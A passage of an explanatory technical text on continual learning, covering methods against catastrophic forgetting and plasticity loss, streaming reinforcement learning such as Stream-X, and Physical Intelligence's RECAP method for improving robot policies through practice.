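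They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play or better. With ordinary training, the agent's total score stayed below 1 because it never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned to play several. However, the agent also had a separate replay buffer for each game, some weights specific to each game, and a module that recognised which game it was playing.

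The method must store two extra numbers for each weight, its old value and its importance. It also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins, which is rarely clear in deployment. As tasks accumulate, it holds more weights close to their old values, leaving fewer free to learn new tasks.

### Updating only part of the network

The arm would also have learned the right grips if its designers had frozen a and trained only b. In a large network, it is harder to know which weights to train. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The added weights can still cause forgetting, because they affect the network's response to old inputs as well as new ones.

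Sparse memory fine-tuning chooses different weights for each batch of data. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory of a million slots replaced part of one layer. The model looks up only a few slots for each token. Some slots help with general matters such as grammar, so training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting. The researchers therefore give each slot i a score for how specific it is to the current batch:

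score(i) = (slot i's share of the lookups in this batch) × log((N + 1)/(nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text they use for comparison, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot that all 1,000 batches use scores zero. When teaching single facts, they train the 500 highest-scoring slots and freeze everything else.

The model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% when the researchers trained all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning requires memory layers, which most models lack, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models. Both papers mainly test factual knowledge. A skill such as handling fragile objects may depend on many more weights than a fact does, so these results may not apply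 to agents that learn from outcome signals.

The evidence on LoRA is mixed. When Marek and colleagues taught a small language model mathematics, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary training. But *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found, as earlier robotics research had, that LoRA helps a vision-language-action model keep abilities it often loses when developers train all its weights.

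### Blocks that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, let every part of a network change, but at different rates. In an ordinary language model in use, the attention layers respond to each new token, while the weights that store long-term knowledge never change. The researchers propose a range of speeds in between, using a chain of blocks:

y = block_k(… block₂(block₁(x)))

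Each block collects its weight changes and applies them together after a set number of steps. If three blocks update every 1, 100 and 10,000 steps, the first adapts immediately while the third still reflects much older experience. When the fast block loses an old skill, a slower one may still contain it. In some versions of the design, the slower levels also determine the fast block's starting weights, so the lost knowledge can return. Most steps change only a small share of the weights, which reduces computation.

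Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle and report promising results on tasks such as learning new languages. The design slows forgetting but does not prevent it. Each block's output feeds into the next, so a change in the fast block can spoil a skill even if the slow blocks haven't changed. If an old task doesn't come up for long enough, the slow blocks will also adapt to newer tasks.

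### Learning from a model's own answers

Developers usually teach a large model a new task in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy demonstrations by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting. They tested a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model on picking up a can in simulation. Because training settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and retaining old skills. As the new skill improved, performance on old tasks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but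 fell with supervised fine-tuning.

They looked for a measure that could predict forgetting and found that the best was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They calculated this as the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's questions:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The measure is zero if these probabilities have not changed. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, even when the researchers scaled each weight's change by its importance, as in elastic weight consolidation. This suggests that penalising changes in behaviour protects against forgetting better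 than penalising changes in weights.

Suppose a model gives a correct short answer 30% of the time, a correct long answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. In an idealised case, rewarding correct answers raises both kinds in proportion, to 75% short and 25% long. Training instead on demonstrations that always give the long answer moves the model to 100% long. Both methods make the model always right, but the demonstrations move it further from its original behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct demonstrations cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

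Shenfeld and colleagues also built demonstrations for the image network that solved the new task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on these demonstrations caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training data mattered more than the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the difference on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of old skills included safety behaviour, since fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training. Many reinforcement learning methods add a penalty for departing from the original model, but removing it had little effect in most of their tests. They concluded that the advantage comes from on-policy data, meaning answers from the model's current version. Slightly old data also worked, as supervised training on answers that the model generated at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting.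 Answers from the original model alone were not enough. This is encouraging for deployed systems, which often have to collect experience for a while before each update.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that on-policy data are necessary and argue that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from the training settings. When they taught a Qwen model to use tools, a lower learning rate (the size of each weight update) and smaller batches reduced its gain on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on old tasks. They also repeated one of Chen and colleagues' tests on a Llama model and found settings at which supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting.

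They then compared supervised fine-tuning with an on-policy method called self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that can see a demonstration guides it token by token. With good settings, the two methods were about equal on science questions and tool use. On US bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on old tasks, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Self-distillation also worked with a wider range of learning rates, though it too caused severe forgetting when the rate was high enough.

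On-policy learning therefore seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but other methods can avoid it too. Its wider margin for error in the choice of settings is valuable in deployment, where nobody can try dozens of settings before each update. Operators still have to test old skills, because Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the weight changes nor the error on the new task gave warning of severe forgetting. They could run fewer tests, though, since three of the nine kinds of test led to the same choice of settings as the full set.

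Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting, especially when the reward covers only a few of the skills a model already has. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* cites Video PreTraining, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos before practising with rewards. Without a KL penalty to keep it close to its earlier behaviour, the agent improved at first, but then its performance collapsed. Its developers attributed the collapse to the loss of skills it had learned from the videos.

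### Networks that stop learning

These fine-tuning experiments involved only a few new tasks, and plasticity loss may take many more to appear. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, those trained in the ordinary way did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. This happened across 30 runs and at every step size they reported.

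They found the same problem in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When they changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction never changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps every attempt failed. An agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so its training data can keep changing even if the world does not.

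Many hidden units in the networks had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights change so that the input is always negative, the unit contributes nothing and gradient descent can no longer adjust it. Other units had become too similar to one another to be very useful.

One remedy for plasticity loss, L2 regularisation, pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. This worked well on the picture tasks, but it made the robot's weights too small for the robot to settle on good behaviour. Adam, a popular method for setting the size of weight updates, often made plasticity loss worse.

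### Resetting little-used units

Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which adds one step to ordinary training: it occasionally resets a hidden unit that contributes little. Each unit has a utility u, which the algorithm updates at every step:

u ← ηu + (1 − η) · |h| · Σₖ|wₖ|

Here h is the unit's output, the wₖ are its outgoing weights, and η is 0.99. For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If its utility was 0.2, the update raises it to 0.201.

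When a reset is due, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility and gives it new random incoming weights, much like those it had before training. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't immediately disturb the network's output. This also gives the unit a utility of zero, which would make it the next to be reset, so the algorithm protects it for a fixed number of updates, such as 1,000. Resets are rare. In the test with 100 kinds of image, a layer of 512 units had about one reset every 200 updates.

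Continual backpropagation eliminated plasticity loss in that test. With slight L2 regularisation, it also kept the walking robot improving throughout 50 million steps on the unchanging floor. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) have since tried it on a simulated quadruped. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources for a systematic study of large language models, so their results do not show how soon such models would lose plasticity.

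Protecting plasticity can cause forgetting. With η at 0.99, a unit's utility mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. If a unit in the cup arm's network is active only for tall glasses, its utility will fall almost to zero after a thousand steps with only mugs. The algorithm may then reset the unit and erase what it had learned about glasses. The test with 100 kinds of image could not reveal this problem, because the network kept training on all the old kinds.

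### Habits worth losing

An agent should forget some of what it has learned. Suppose the kitchen replaces its mugs with ones that the arm should grip at 7 cm. The old 6 cm grip is now wrong, and the arm should forget it. In the earlier case, by contrast, training on glasses moved the mug grip to 8 cm without any evidence about mugs. A test that still uses the old mugs would count both changes as forgetting.

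The remedies can also preserve outdated behavior. Elastic weight consolidation resists any change to the weight a, whatever the reason. If half the mug examples in a replay buffer come from the old mugs, training will settle on 6.5 cm, which is wrong for both kinds of mug. Examples a model generates for itself will also reproduce its old behavior.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that efficient learning requires a controlled amount of forgetting. In its reinforcement learning experiments, agents performed best with medium-sized replay buffers. A small buffer soon loses useful experience, while a large one can hold many records of behaviour the agent has since abandoned.

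Deleting the oldest records is a crude solution because old experience can become useful again, as it does each time the two cup suppliers swap. Deleting by age may also remove the arm's only example of how to recover from a rare accident before it removes any record of the discarded mugs.

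## Learning from each experience as it arrives

A streaming learner updates from each experience once and then discards it, so it needs no rule for choosing which records to delete. It may still keep fixed-size summaries of the past, such as eligibility traces or a running average of its sensor readings.

An agent with a replay buffer can also learn online, because it can update while it works. Suppose the cup arm keeps a million records and draws 32 at random after every action. It learns from each dropped cup about 32 times before newer records replace that one, but half of those updates come more than 500,000 actions after the drop. A streaming arm learns from each drop only once, immediately after it happens.

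### Why single updates upset a deep network

Early temporal-difference methods were streaming methods, and they worked well with tables and simple linear formulas. Deep networks are harder to update one experience at a time. The step size α sets how far the weights move, but the change in the prediction also depends on how sensitive it is to those weights. For one update without traces, the change is roughly:

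change in V(s) ≈ α · δ · ‖g‖²

Here δ is the temporal-difference error. The gradient g lists how much V(s) changes with each weight, and ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of those numbers.

In the tilting cup example, the value was 0.6, the next prediction was 0.2 and δ was −0.4. With α = 0.1 and ‖g‖² = 1, the value falls by 0.04, as before. But if a different camera view makes ‖g‖² = 30, the value falls by 1.2, to −0.6, which is impossible for a chance of success. The error is now +0.8, twice as large as before and in the opposite direction. Successive camera images are usually similar, so the next updates may keep doubling the error.

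A much smaller step size would prevent this, but then the arm would learn almost nothing from views with a small gradient. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) calls these two problems overshooting and undershooting. Replay makes both less severe. In a batch of 100 experiences, one extreme error has only a hundredth of the weight, and because the batch is drawn at random, it mixes different situations. A streaming arm learns without that mixing, so an hour of handling only mugs can make it worse at gripping glasses.

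### Standard methods without their buffers

DeepMind's researchers noticed in 2015 that DQN could become unstable without its replay buffer. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, found that the problem is widespread and named it the stream barrier. In the current version of the paper, which revises their method and expands the experiments, they tested DQN on 58 Atari games, and PPO and SAC on 50 simulated control tasks, cutting each method's store of experience to a single step. SAC (soft actor–critic) is a popular replay-based method for controlling movement, while PPO normally collects a short run of experience, learns from it and discards it. They also tested classical Q-learning and an actor–critic method with deep networks. For every method and task, they tried 30 combinations of settings and kept the best.

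Scores for each task ran from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best result that any method achieved. The median score was below 0.001 for DQN, 0.04 for SAC and 0.07 for PPO. The classical actor–critic method scored 0.003, and some of its runs diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks. Q-learning scored 0.15. DQN scored 0.66 with a buffer of a million steps.

When the researchers varied the amount of stored experience, median performance stayed poor with small and moderate buffers and recovered only with larger ones. Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers*, that standard methods fail with small buffers. They developed a streaming method and used it to train a robot arm and a mobile robot. They describe this as the first effective deep reinforcement learning on real robots using only streaming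 updates.

### The Stream-X recipe

Elsayed and colleagues overcame the barrier with Stream-X, a set of additions to classical streaming methods. Stream-Q applies them to Q-learning, and Stream-AC to an actor–critic method.

Stream-X first puts the inputs on a common scale. Otherwise, if a robot arm measured height in millimetres and gripper opening in metres, the height readings might be thousands of times larger and would dominate the updates. Stream-X keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each input, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If heights have averaged 400 mm with a standard deviation of 50 mm, a height of 500 mm becomes 2.

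Rewards also need scaling, since one game may give a single point for a success and another thousands. The typical size of the return would be the natural scale, but the return depends on future rewards, so Stream-X keeps a discounted sum of past rewards, U ← γU + r, and divides each reward by that sum's running standard deviation. The researchers prove that U and the return have the same average variance over an episode of fixed length if the reward statistics don't change during the episode.

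The next additions stabilise the network's internal representations. Layer normalisation rescales the totals entering each hidden layer's units to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do totals of 200, 400 and 600. Later layers therefore receive signals of a steady size even as earlier layers change. Stream-X also starts with about 95% of the weights at zero, though training can change all of them. Each early update affects fewer connections as a result, which can reduce how much learning in one situation disrupts what the network has learned about different ones.

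At every step, the agent calculates the temporal-difference error δ and adds the current gradient to the eligibility trace z. Their product is the base update:

u = δz

A classical streaming method changes the weights by αu. Stream-X first limits the size of the change.

### Limiting one huge error

For each weight, Stream-X keeps a slowly fading record v of the largest recent update and divides the new update by it:

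v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu/(v + ε)

The constant β = 0.99995 makes the record fade, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α in one step.

Suppose α is 0.0003 and a weight's largest recent update was 0.5. Then a faulty sensor reading produces an update of −100, followed by another ordinary update of 0.5. Ignoring ε, the weight changes as follows:

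| Event | u | v | Change without the limit | Change with the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00015 | 0.0003 |
| Faulty reading | −100 | 100 | −0.03 | −0.0003 |
| Next ordinary update | 0.5 | 99.995 | 0.00015 | 0.0000015 |

With the limit, the faulty reading undoes one ordinary update instead of 200. RMSProp, a common optimiser that divides by a running average of recent gradient sizes, gives less protection because a sudden spike barely affects the average at first. At a typical setting, a spike could move the weight by almost 32 times α.

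The protection slows later learning. After the faulty reading, an ordinary update moves the weight only 1/200 as far as before. The record v halves about every 13,900 steps, so it would take roughly 106,000 steps to return to 0.5. If the large error was a real sign that the world had changed, this delay could seriously hurt performance.

The 2024 version of Stream-X used a different optimiser, overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), which reduced one step size shared by the whole network:

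α_new = α / max(1, ακ · max(1, |δ|) · ‖z‖₁)

Here κ sets how strictly the optimiser limits its updates, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the traces. A larger network has more traces to add up, so each weight moves less. If all the traces are equal and the limit is active, doubling the number of weights halves each weight's movement. The current optimiser avoids this by giving each weight its own limit.

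However, limiting each weight does not limit the prediction. If 10,000 weights each affect a prediction one for one, changes of 0.0003 in the same direction add up to 3. Sharifnassab and colleagues instead choose the change they want in the prediction and work out the step size from it. To correct a fraction η of the error, they set:

α = η/‖g‖²

In the earlier example with ‖g‖² = 30, setting η to 0.1 gives a step size of about 0.0033, and the value falls by 0.04 instead of 1.2. The full method adjusts this formula for eligibility traces and limits changes to the policy in a similar way. On a simulated humanoid, it earned an average return of 6,227, compared with 4,920 for Stream-AC with the older optimiser. Without reward scaling, the returns fell to 5,534 and 1,011, so the new method depends less on scaling. Its weakness is that a small gradient leads to a large step, which can change predictions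 for other situations that share the same weights.

### How well the recipe works

Elsayed and colleagues ran each Stream-X algorithm with the same settings on every task. Stream-SARSA, a close relative of Stream-Q, had a median score of 0.975 on the Atari games, well above DQN with its million-step buffer. Stream-RAC, another actor–critic version, scored 0.52 on the control tasks, compared with a median of 1.0 for the better of ordinary PPO and SAC on each task. Streaming therefore still trails the best buffered methods in control, although picking the better of two algorithms for each task favors the buffered side.

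The researchers developed the recipe on five of the 50 control tasks, so those five are not an independent test. The Atari games are a better test because the researchers chose the settings on simplified versions of the games and then left those settings unchanged.

They also removed one ingredient at a time. The simulated humanoid needed layer normalisation and input scaling, while the simulated four-legged Ant robot became severely unstable without the new optimiser. In the racing game Enduro, only removing the optimiser did much harm. The experiments support the combination for a wide range of tasks but do not show that every task needs every part.

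### A changing floor, a real robot and a microcontroller

To test adaptation, the researchers switched the floor under the simulated Ant between high friction (a coefficient of 2.0) and almost none (0.02) every 2 million steps. The agent received no signal that the floor had changed. Over 20 million steps and 60 runs, Stream-AC recovered after each switch. On average, each time a floor returned, it performed at least as well as it had the previous time on that floor.

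SAC learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed when the floor first changed and never properly recovered. PPO avoided such a collapse but, unlike Stream-AC, did not improve over repeated visits. Old data may explain SAC's initial trouble, since most of its million-step buffer came from the previous floor, but not why SAC still did badly after new experience had filled the buffer. Smaller buffers helped on some floors but did not let SAC keep adapting. Stream-AC's normalisation and update limits may therefore matter as much as its lack of replay. The results also leave open whether Stream-AC remembered each floor or learned it again.

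The team then ran Stream-AC on a physical version of the Ant robot in a working laboratory. The robot had to turn towards a fixed compass direction, using its joint and motion sensors and a camera whose images passed through a pretrained, frozen vision network. Each attempt lasted two minutes. Over 11 hours, people came and went, other robots moved around, and the daylight faded. The robot made large errors at first, still pointed consistently off target after six hours, and had almost eliminated that error by ten hours. This shows that streaming can work on a physical robot while its surroundings change, but the researchers did not test whether the robot would have learned faster with replay.

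A third test ran the learning on a microcontroller measuring 4.5 by 2.5 cm, with 512 KB of memory. Stream-Q learned to play the video game Pong from images of 32 by 32 pixels, using a network with 4,539 weights. The game, the agent and the network updates all ran on the chip. Over a run of 500,000 steps, the agent won about 45% of its games in the first 50,000 steps and about 97% in the last 50,000. The network's weights, traces and running statistics took up about 70 KB, while storing a million images of that size would need about 1 GB. A buffer of 100 images would have fit, but the earlier tests suggest that standard methods would still have been unreliable with such a small buffer.

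### Pretrained robots that meet a sudden change

Learning to walk from scratch takes a long time, so a deployed robot would normally start with a trained policy. Vitchutripop and colleagues at Yale University tested this arrangement in simulation in 2026. They first trained a four-legged robot with PPO to walk to a target. They then switched to streaming learning for 500,000 steps under familiar conditions before introducing one of three changes.

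The researchers disabled three of the robot's action signals to imitate a stuck back leg, shifted the targets to one side, or made the floor slippery. The slippery floor is hard to interpret physically because the reported friction coefficient is −1.8, and no real floor has negative friction. Learning continued for another 1.5 million steps, and every 10,000 steps they paused it to measure the success rate over 50 attempts. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

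They compared several versions of Stream-AC with the older optimisers. One of these optimisers, adaptive ObGD, also scales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent updates. Some versions added layer normalisation or continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units. The table gives the success rates of the Stream-AC version with the highest peak in each test and of the better of two PPO versions.

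| Robot and change | Frozen policy | Streaming, peak | Streaming, average | PPO, peak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadruped, stuck leg | 6% | 97% | 75% | 49% |
| Quadruped, shifted target | 0% | 85% | 44% | 9% |
| Quadruped, slippery floor | 0% | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Arm pushing a cube, shifted target | 0% | 78% | 23% | not tested |
| Humanoid moving a box, impaired joints | 8% | 25% | 12% | not tested |

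The often-quoted gain of up to 90% is the rise of about 90 percentage points, from 6% to 97%, in the test with the stuck leg. It compares the frozen policy with the best of 150 checks during learning. The averages are a better guide to what an owner would experience, although they include the period before the robot has adapted. Streaming's averages were still much better than those of the frozen policy and PPO in all three walking tests. The researchers did not compare streaming with a method that uses a large replay buffer.

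The choice of optimiser greatly affected the results. With Adam, a standard optimiser, the streaming robot reached only 19% with the stuck leg. Layer normalisation gave the best results with the shifted target and the slippery floor. Continual backpropagation led to the earliest recovery after the target shifted, but also to the largest decline during the familiar period.

Learning was less stable for manipulation. The settings that worked for walking made every policy diverge quickly, so the researchers retuned the optimisers extensively. When the target for the cube moved, all versions recovered at first, then slowly declined to a success rate of around 20%. The humanoid improved only modestly. The researchers suggest that pushing a cube may require more precision than walking, and that single noisy updates may work poorly for the humanoid's much larger set of possible movements.

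These results come from older optimisers, and the current Stream-X may do better. But if a robot adapted and then lost the new skill while conditions stayed the same, somebody would have to notice when its performance peaked and stop the learning there. The experiment also took many steps. At 20 actions a second, a real robot would need about 21 hours to complete 1.5 million steps.

### Streaming or replay

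A streaming learner can respond to a change in its next update, while a replay learner may continue to draw mostly old records. But Murillo-González and Liu (2025) point out in *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning* that a robot may fit passing noise if it updates its model of its own movements too readily, and may miss a real change if it updates too cautiously. For example, a wet patch on the floor and a worn wheel can look alike for the first few seconds. Designers still have to decide how strongly the robot should react to new data.

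Old data can also make adaptation safer. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a quadruped and a small race car. In these runs, policies trained in simulation could get worse when they started learning on the real machine. The value function overestimates some actions because the real physics differs from the simulator's. The policy then favours those actions and enters situations where the estimates are even less accurate. Keeping the simulation data in the buffer helped to prevent this, because the data kept the network stable while it adapted, even though they were partly wrong about the real robot. Updating the value function several times before each change to the policy also helped.

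Streaming clearly needs less memory and computing power than replay. In Sharifnassab and colleagues' tests, one SAC update required more than 100 times as many calculations as one update of their streaming method. But replay can use much less storage than it usually does. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) describes a method that keeps a small buffer of recent steps and compresses older ones into linked summaries that each span several steps. In a pinball task and twelve Atari games, it performed as well as a large buffer while using 10 to 50 times less storage. That saving would shrink the 1 GB of Pong images to between 20 and 100 MB. This is small for a household robot, but even 20 MB is about 40 times the microcontroller's memory.

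Some tasks require an agent to remember what it observed earlier, such as which cupboards it has already checked. Networks usually learn what to remember by working backwards through stored steps, which a streaming agent doesn't have. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) instead keeps a running record of how each weight has affected the network's memory. The method was competitive with batch-trained PPO on five memory tasks and on movement tasks with some of the state hidden.

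Discarding experience also helps with privacy. A home robot that learns on its own hardware doesn't have to store camera images of the family or send them to a company. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, give this as a reason to use streaming. But a network's weights can retain information about its training data, so someone may still be able to learn about the images after they are deleted.

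Streaming's main disadvantage is its poor use of data. Reusing past experience often makes learning about ten times as efficient, according to As and colleagues. Nilaksh and colleagues tried to extract more from each experience by also training the network to predict its own internal representation of the next five states. On 26 Atari games, after 40 million frames, this raised Stream-Q's typical score from 0.23 to 0.37, where 1 is human-level play. Another streaming method improved from 0.03 to 0.62. The extra training takes more computing time. It also requires storing five recent states, which slightly relaxes the rule against keeping data. A five-step replay buffer barely helped a streaming version of DQN, so the stored states alone do not explain the gain.

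Another approach is to store new lessons where they cannot interfere with old ones. Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026), in *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning*, combined a fast memory that does not generalise with a frozen language model that does. Their agent plays a mouse in a garden. Before deciding whether to approach, eat, hide or run, it asks the language model questions such as whether an animal is bigger than the mouse. The agent learned from single experiences about as efficiently as from small batches, without replay. The task has only 24 kinds of object and a few actions, so it is much simpler than controlling a robot.

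The better choice depends on whether memory or experience is scarcer. A chip with half a megabyte of memory may have no practical alternative to streaming. The cup arm has room for a buffer, and every experiment may break a cup, so it will usually do better by learning from each drop many times.

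## Robots that improve at a task by practising it

A robot arm that learns to handle cups from scratch will break many of them before it becomes useful. Developers of general-purpose robots therefore usually start with a vision-language-action model already trained by imitation, then improve it through practice. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough in these models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had trained a large language model, which could also process images, to generate robot actions directly.

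These models typically have two parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model produces 50 actions at a time, a sequence called an action chunk, which is enough for one second of movement. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, perhaps 20 actions, and then the model generates a new chunk from fresh images.

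### Slower than the people it copies

The model learns these movements from tens of thousands of hours of recordings, mostly of people operating robots by remote control. Small errors compound when the model acts on its own, and imitation also tends to make a robot slow. In a test of plugging in an Ethernet cable, human operators needed a median of 146 steps (about 2.9 seconds), while the model trained on their demonstrations needed 228 (about 4.6 seconds). *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the model moving up to the port, backing off, adjusting and trying again, sometimes several times. More demonstrations would not easily fix this, because people are inconsistent at such precise work and imitation does not reward finishing sooner.

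Researchers already knew that robots could learn useful skills from hours of real practice. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had a four-legged robot learn to roll off its back, stand up and walk in one hour. Its software learned to predict the results of actions, then used those predictions to train the policy on imagined attempts. When the researchers started pushing the robot over, it adapted within ten minutes. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) got the same type of robot walking in about 20 minutes without a prediction model, on surfaces that included grass and a hiking trail. They credit careful engineering more than any new algorithm. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined practice with demonstrations and human corrections. Their method, HIL-SERL,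 learned delicate manipulation within hours. All these projects trained fairly small networks for one task at a time, without the broad knowledge of a vision-language-action model.

### How RECAP turns practice into training data

Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in November 2025 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. The method trains the whole vision-language-action model on practice, and the company calls the result π*0.6. After a first stage of training on demonstrations, the model improves in rounds:

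1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. In some attempts an operator stands by to take over and correct mistakes.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Engineers retrain a value function on all the data for the task so far.
4. The value function rates every stretch of movement, and the software tags each one as positive or negative.
5. Engineers retrain the model on all the data, with the tags as an extra input.

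The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. In a successful attempt, the return at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction, so in effect it estimates how much longer the robot will need, with failure counted as a very long time.

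The value function is a vision-language model with a 670-million-parameter backbone. It divides the possible returns, rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, into 201 bins and assigns each bin a probability. The value is the probability-weighted average of the bins. For example, if the model assigns an 80% chance to −0.2 and a 20% chance to −1, the value is −0.36. The model is trained to predict the bin that contains the return an attempt actually produced, so training on an attempt has to wait until it ends. The company acknowledges that temporal-difference learning, which doesn't require this wait, might give better estimates, but found its own approach simple and reliable.

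The advantage of a movement is the change in the prediction over the next 50 steps, or one second, including the rewards along the way:

A = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀) + V(after) − V(before)

If the cup arm has an estimated 400 steps to go, V is −400 before rescaling. One second (50 steps) later, the estimate is 320 steps. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the arm is 30 steps ahead of the prediction. If the cup slips instead and the estimate rises to 500, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 400 = −150.

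The software then compares each advantage with a threshold and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. Physical Intelligence usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, it raised the threshold so that only about 10% did. The software always tags human corrections as positive, on the assumption that the operator's movements were good.

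### Learning from failures without copying them

Training then minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the data:

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

Here a is the recorded movement, o is what the robot observed, ℓ is the instruction, I is the tag, and π is the probability that the model gives to the movement. The first term trains the model to predict the movement without the tag, and the second trains it to do so with the tag. In practice, the engineers leave the tag out of a random 30% of examples, so they don't need to choose a value for α. The exact probability of a continuous movement is hard to compute, so they instead use a measure of how well the action expert reconstructs the movement from noise.

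The training data therefore includes clumsy grasps, but most of them follow a negative tag. When the robot is working, its input always includes the positive tag, which prompts it to make the kind of movement that followed that tag in training.

The cup arm's log had one handle grip for every two rim grips. Suppose the software tags 80% of the handle grips and 50% of the rim grips as positive. A model that fits these data perfectly will reach for the handle 33% of the time when given no tag, 44% when given a positive tag and 17% when given a negative one.

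Copying only the successful attempts would also give 44% in this simple case. The tags do more in a long task, because they apply to each second of movement. A good grasp in an attempt that later failed can still be positive, and a hesitation in a successful attempt can be negative. The difference between the tagged and untagged predictions also allows a further step:

new π(a) ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

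With β = 1, this is the prediction with the positive tag. With β = 2, the arm would reach for the handle 56% of the time, more often than in any of the training data. This extra step depends on the negative examples, because if every movement had a positive tag, the two predictions would be identical and raising β would change nothing. Physical Intelligence mostly uses β = 1, because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

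In theory, the new policy performs at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. This guarantee assumes that the advantages are correct, but in practice they are estimated with a value function, which can be wrong.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras. Each task had strict conditions for success. An espresso, for example, counted as a success only if the robot ground and tamped the coffee, pulled the shot and served it within 200 seconds, without spilling coffee or dropping the portafilter. Throughput, the number of successes per hour, depends on both speed and reliability.

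| Task | Time limit | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | two rounds of 300 attempts | success above 90%, throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
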